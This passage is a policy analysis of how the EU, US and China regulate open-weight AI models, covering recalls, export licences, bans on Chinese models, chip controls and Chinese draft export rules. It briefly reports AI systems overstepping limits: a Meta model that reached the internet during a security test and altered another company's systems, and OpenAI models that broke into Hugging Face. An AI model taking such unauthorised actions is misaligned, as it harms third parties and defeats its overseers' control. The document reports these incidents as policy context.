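| Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek | Not among the first signatories in August 2025; unclear since |

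PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported that Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice. The refusal is not a breach, because the Code is voluntary, but Meta still has to comply with the AI Act.

Fines will probably take longer. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law taking effect for the largest platforms, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year.

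Orrick (2024) notes that the AI Act, unlike the Digital Services Act, does not directly empower the Commission to interview people or inspect offices in most cases. The AI Office therefore depends heavily on documents and on access to models. It can download an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3 and test it without asking Z.ai, but it would still need Z.ai's records to find out how much compute the training took or what Z.ai's own safety tests showed.

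### What a recall could achieve

A recall is the strongest of these powers and the least suited to open weights. The Act defines a recall of an AI system as a measure that aims to have it returned, taken out of service or disabled, and a withdrawal as one that aims to stop further supply. The Act does not define either term separately for models, but the meanings are presumably similar.

If the Commission required Z.ai to withdraw GLM-5.3, Z.ai could close its service to European customers, end its agreements with hosts there and delete its uploads. A recall would also require Z.ai to ask everyone with a copy to stop using the model, and Z.ai could not make them comply. The MIT licence of GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 has no clause for revoking the permission it gives.

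The order would bind only the provider. Hugging Face does not become the provider of GLM-5.3 by storing the files, and a bank does not become the provider by running them on its own servers. National authorities could act against a product that contains the model if the product itself breaks the rules, but a recall of the model would not automatically make every product containing it illegal.

A recall could still have some effect. Large companies and public bodies would probably stop using a model the Commission had declared dangerous, partly for fear of liability, and many hosts would stop offering it. But people who wanted the model for crime would ignore the recall, just as they would ignore a corrected version.

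Restricting a model before its weights are public would be far more effective than restricting it afterwards. But a ban on publishing the GLM-5.4 weights in the EU alone would achieve little, since anyone elsewhere could download and share them. For a ban to work, Z.ai would have to withhold the weights worldwide, and the Commission's authority covers only the EU market.

### Providers outside the EU

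The AI Act applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin says in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing a request for information, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation is "finable on its own".

A fine is hard to collect from a company with no office or assets in Europe. The Commission's practical leverage is access to European customers. Z.ai sells subscriptions and earns a share of what Amazon's customers pay for GLM-5.3, so it has some European business to lose, but a developer that only publishes weights has almost none. The exemption weakens enforcement further, because a qualifying provider doesn't need a representative in the EU whom the AI Office could contact. Systemic-risk status would restore the duty to appoint one.

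A developer can also avoid becoming a provider in the EU by excluding the region. The European Commission accepts this if the exclusion is clear and unequivocal and covers both distribution and use, including in products meant for Europe. Tencent, for example, excluded the EU in the licence for its Hunyuan models. Z.ai has not excluded the EU for GLM-5.1, since the MIT licence grants the same rights everywhere.

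If a company then builds an excluded model into a product and sells it in the EU, it becomes the provider of the model as well as the product. A software firm in Munich, for example, would have to describe how a developer in China trained the model and publish a summary of training data it had never seen. If the model had systemic risk, the firm would also have to evaluate it, report incidents and put security measures in place. It would probably be breaking the licence too. The rule makes somebody in Europe answerable for the model, but hardly any company could meet these duties without the developer's help. In practice, European firms would have to choose another model. The rule would have little effect on people who download the excluded model for private use.

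## How the United States and China approach open weights

The EU can restrict a model only in its own market, while the US and Chinese governments have direct power over the companies that train nearly all of the most capable models. Both governments considered limits on open weights in the second half of 2026, but by early December neither had publicly stopped a company from releasing a model's weights.

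### Where a government can intervene

| Point | Instrument | Whom it reaches | Effect once copies are abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | Limits on chips, action against distillation | Chip makers, cloud companies, developers | None on existing models, but it can delay better ones |
| Before release | Compulsory tests | Developers the government can punish | None |
| At release | Licences or export rules for weights | Developers the government can punish | None |
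| Distribution | Orders to repositories and hosting companies | Companies that do business in the country | The files become harder to find, but copies keep working |
| Use | Bans on certain users, purchasing rules, compulsory disclosure | Law-abiding organisations in the country | None on users abroad |

Tests and licences have to come before the weights are published. A government can still issue orders to repositories and users afterwards, but those orders bind only people within its jurisdiction.

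A government can make the developer of a closed model switch it off. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, even inside the United States, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The administration lifted the order nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to extra safeguards, as *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) reports.

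### American rules on testing

The Trump administration has a voluntary safety review for new models but has disclosed little about it. In early August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described the safety measures as secret and reported that lawmakers criticised the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc". *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) says the review apparently excludes open-weight models, partly because of a campaign led by Nvidia and a start-up association.

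MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, uses two Meta models to illustrate the problem. During a security test, the closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of a newer version, Muse Spark 1.2, which would apparently exempt that version from the review. Yet open-weight models need the review more, because Meta can still correct a closed model for every user after release.

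Developers can test an open-weight model with its refusals removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This answers the common objection that testing such models is pointless because users can remove the safeguards. It is a better answer than MacCarthy's, which is that people can defeat the safeguards of closed models too, for example by fine-tuning them.

Compulsory tests also need a consequence for models that fail. MacCarthy would ban those models, which would require new law. A broad AI bill, the FRONTIER Act, was pending in the House of Representatives in August. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the Democrat Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and Democrats, who won both houses in November, will then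 take control of Congress. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) considers strong AI legislation much more likely as a result, though it would still need President Trump's signature.

Some US states already have rules for AI developers. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) observes that many legal frameworks do not distinguish open-weight models from closed ones, and neither do the two best-known state laws. California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a report on each new model by the time they release it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar thresholds and a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

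Neither law forbids a developer from publishing its weights, but a company that gives a large model away must complete the same paperwork as one that sells access. Training GLM-5.1 took about a twelfth of the compute required for these laws to apply.

### Export licences and free speech

The United States has so far avoided export rules that would require developers to get a licence before publishing weights that foreigners can download. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced controls on the weights of the most capable closed models but excluded open-weight ones, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*. The Trump administration soon announced that it would undo these controls. In August 2025 its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, opposed restricting open-weight models and favoured exporting them, according to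 Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025).

One practical objection to export controls is that they have historically worked far worse for software and data than for physical goods (Sherman, 2026, *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*). Just Security argues that controls on open models would end open access by forcing developers to check who their users are, and would do little about misuse at home.

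American developers could also challenge a licence requirement under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, meaning rules that let officials block publication in advance. Mark and Scher (2025) think the amendment probably does not protect weights, but they would still consider a restriction on open release a prior restraint. They also conclude that an agency would need authority from Congress. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but still recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. These might include short deadlines for officials and quick access to a court.

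A Chinese company that publishes from China does not need an American export licence. Even a strict American export rule would therefore have restricted Meta and Nvidia but not the release of GLM-5.1. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they target the right chokepoints. The most promising one is the supply of advanced chips, which Chinese developers need for training and American companies largely control.

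### What Washington has done about Chinese models

The administration's tone towards Chinese models hardened in 2026. In April Kratsios accused China of stealing American AI companies' work on an "industrial scale", and in July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions on Chinese companies found to have used distillation to steal that work.

Officials also considered discouraging American companies from using Chinese models without banning them, through measures such as purchasing rules and security warnings. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that in 2025 the Commerce Department examined whether to put several Chinese AI companies on its Entity List, which it says would effectively block American access to their technology. But the list formally restricts what people may supply to a company, not what they may download from it. A listing would make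 hosting companies and large customers wary, and could cut the developer off from American chips, but it would not clearly make running a copy of GLM-5.1 illegal.

By mid-October the department had listed none of them over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). A week later, Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry had nevertheless objected to the threat of sanctions.

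Officials have most recently discussed a milder proposal, which would make companies state on their websites which Chinese models they use, according to the Reuters report *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (AsiaOne, 2026). Airbnb, for example, runs its customer service agent on Alibaba's Qwen. The company says it uses only a few Chinese models and runs them through approved American providers. It was unclear in November whether the disclosure proposal had much support. Two Republican House committee chairs are also investigating American companies' use of Chinese models.

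The companies' answers show that a "Chinese model" would be hard to define. The programming tool Cursor built its Composer 2 on a version of Kimi. Thomson Reuters says it "substantially retrained" Qwen and runs it entirely on its own infrastructure. A rule that covers such derivatives would require companies to trace where their weights came from, but if the rule left them out, companies could easily avoid it with a little fine-tuning. A US government website also used an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations, even though the FBI had accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's technology.

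### A ban on running GLM-5.1

If Congress banned American companies from running GLM-5.1, an insurer in Ohio would delete the model and pay for a different one, but a criminal abroad who had already downloaded the weights could keep using it.

| Aim | What the ban achieves |
|---|---|
| Prevent espionage | Something: it removes any hidden bias or weakness that Z.ai's training put into the weights |
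| Reduce dependence | Something: fewer companies build products that need Z.ai's next version |
| Protect American competitors | A good deal: some customers have to switch to American models, often at a higher price |
| Stop crime from abroad | Nothing |

The ban would do less to prevent espionage than one might expect, because the main danger is that a company sends confidential text to computers in China, and banning only Z.ai's own service would prevent that. John Moolenaar, one of the two Republican chairs, told Reuters that risks remain even when companies host the models themselves. He is right, since the model might write insecure code, but testing it and limiting what it can access would reduce such risks with fewer drawbacks than a ban.

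The ban also does little about dependence on GLM-5.1 itself, since the company in Ohio needs Z.ai only for newer versions.

The ban could make crime harder to fight, because an American company under attack would lose a tool for investigating it. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 for such an investigation. Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, notes that downloadable weights could make a ban nearly impossible to enforce even within the United States.

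MacCarthy is more optimistic about a ban on dangerous models. He argues that criminals would have to get the weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on an American cloud service, and US law can reach both. But Z.ai also posts its weights on the Chinese site ModelScope, and one server of the kind many companies own can run GLM-5.1. He is more convincing when he argues that a ban would drive a model underground, making it unattractive to ordinary users. Laws against child abuse images don't eliminate the images either, but they make them harder to find. This argument supports removing a model that is dangerous in itself, but not banning GLM-5.1, which added little to what attackers already had.

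MacCarthy accepts that copies outside US jurisdiction remain a problem and sees cooperation with China as the solution. He would make access to the American market conditional on safety tests for all models, open or closed, which would give China a reason to cooperate. Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask what an American ban on Chinese models would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it uses. Other governments might well see such a ban as a precedent for banning American models.

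### Chips and distillation

Limits on chips affect the development of future models, so they avoid the problem of existing copies. In August, The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* reported plans to restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad. The rule took effect on 19 November and requires licences for chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it entirely loses access to these chips abroad.

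Congress may go further in the annual defence bill. The negotiated text, which the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released on 8 December, contains the AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match acts. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), these would limit exports of chips and chipmaking machines. Both houses still had to vote on the bill, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), and Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the export controls within days. None of the three acts is aimed at people who download models.

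Some critics doubt that such controls are worthwhile. Schiffer (2026) argues in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* that they can no longer decide who leads in AI, and Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for abandoning those that fail to achieve their aims. Chinese open-weight models have come within months of the best American ones despite the controls. But even a six-month delay would give defenders more time to repair software, so controls can be useful even if they don't decide who leads. They also delay harmless models along with dangerous ones.

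Action against distillation works in a similar way. To copy a model's abilities, a developer needs a great many of its answers, so the model's owner can try to detect and block the requests. In October Anthropic introduced a feature called "preserved thinking", which Zhou says stops users from editing earlier parts of a conversation to extract the model's reasoning. Such defences need no new law and can slow the development of the next Chinese model, but they cannot remove abilities that developers have already copied.

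### A safe harbour for American open weights

The United States could also offer companies better alternatives to Chinese models. American open-weight models already include Nvidia's Nemotron and Reflection AI's Beam, but the three most-used models on OpenRouter in October were all Chinese.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that labs claiming an antitrust safe harbour should have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. The leading American labs want this safe harbour, a legal guarantee that they can cooperate on security without being prosecuted as a cartel. In September, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported an attempt to give them one.

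A schedule would help businesses, which cannot plan around American releases now because those releases are voluntary and irregular. The institute also expects hosts to compete and push prices towards the cost of computing, as they do with Chinese models. The proposal uses a reward, so it raises fewer free-speech problems than a licence would.

The plan's success depends largely on what counts as "capable". Labs would want to publish old models to protect their business, but a year-old model would trail the Chinese ones, and few companies would switch to it. Publishing recent models would also give attackers more capable tools. The independent evaluation is meant to prevent this, but a fixed schedule puts pressure on evaluators to approve a model in time, much as the announced date for the GLM-5.3 weights put pressure on Z.ai. The plan would work better if a lab that failed an evaluation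 could postpone the release and keep its safe harbour.

### Openness and control in Chinese policy

On 17 July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, President Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that Beijing wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them. Webster disagrees with some observers who took Xi's call as a commitment to open weights whatever the risk. Xi's next point was to "ensure security and controllability", and he ended by calling for better protection against loss of control. The phrase about open source also dates from a 2017 government plan, well before today's language models.

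He says open releases benefit China by putting Chinese technology into products around the world, attracting investors to start-ups and undercutting expensive American services. He adds that they also suit companies that lack the chips to serve many customers themselves.

Webster thinks the Chinese government could stop companies from publishing weights, and infers that it did not consider the risk of GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 unacceptable. He doubts that fear of dissidents would change its mind, since identity checks and surveillance already make it hard to organise online in China. He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests is more likely to do so. He wrote in August, before the weights of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. Both are much better at hacking than the models he discussed, and the government allowed both releases.

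But Reuters had reported in July that Chinese officials were talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

### The draft export rules of October 2026

On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's export control list. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) reports that companies would not be allowed to export 14 of the 40 and would need a licence for the other 26. The ministry calls the revision routine and says it is not aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*.

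For AI models, the draft distinguishes several cases:

| Case | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Foreigners use a model through an API, app or website | Exempt |
| The technology is already public through an open-source release or academic paper | Exempt |
| A company exports restricted technology as open source | Licence needed, with a simplified procedure |
| A company installs an unpublished restricted model abroad | Licence needed |
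| A company exports the core technology of a model trained on key sensitive national data | Prohibited |

According to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a model is restricted if its training took at least 10^26 operations, it has at least two trillion parameters, or it ranks among the ten most capable in the world. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Max meet the size criterion and DeepSeek V4 Pro meets the ranking criterion, but their published versions are exempt. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 also meets the size criterion, but it does not qualify for the exemption because it is closed.

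The draft exempts GLM-5.1 because its weights have been public since April. Z.ai has not published the weights of GLM-5.4, and would apparently need a licence to do so if the model ranks in the top ten. The draft also restricts technology for finding software flaws with AI, which might cover a successor to GLM-5.3. The simplified procedure would still let Beijing refuse, but only before publication, because the weights would be exempt once public. It is unclear, however, whether uploading files to a public website counts as an export.

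The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. In the meantime, exporters have to register certain transfers of the listed technologies. Moonshot nonetheless published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November.

In September the two governments also set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. They have common ground on misuse, since the Chinese draft would prohibit exports of AI technology that generates and modifies malicious code. But Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard, in these or other countries, for deciding when a developer may publish an advanced model.

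### Countries that depend on foreign models

Most countries have no company that can train a model like GLM-5.3, and Schiffer expects most governments and start-ups to build on open models. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) compares China's approach to Huawei's earlier strategy in telecoms: China gives the weights away, sells the technology around them and profits from the resulting dependence.

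Both governments have shown that access to new models is uncertain. The United States cut off foreign users of Fable 5 overnight, and China is preparing a rule that could stop future weights from leaving the country. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, linked such a change to national independence in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published in October.

Downloaded weights protect a country against suddenly losing access to a model, but not against falling behind. If Chinese companies stopped publishing tomorrow, a ministry running GLM-5.3 would have a model that fell steadily behind those of other countries and of attackers with access to something newer. That would soon matter if the ministry used the model to defend a power grid, though it would hardly matter for translating letters.

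A government can reduce the risk by keeping its own copies of the weights, training people to adapt them and making sure its software works with more than one model. Malaysia is building two separate national AI systems with American and Chinese technology, according to a headline in Techkoll. Building two systems costs more than choosing one supplier, but neither Washington nor Beijing could cut off both.
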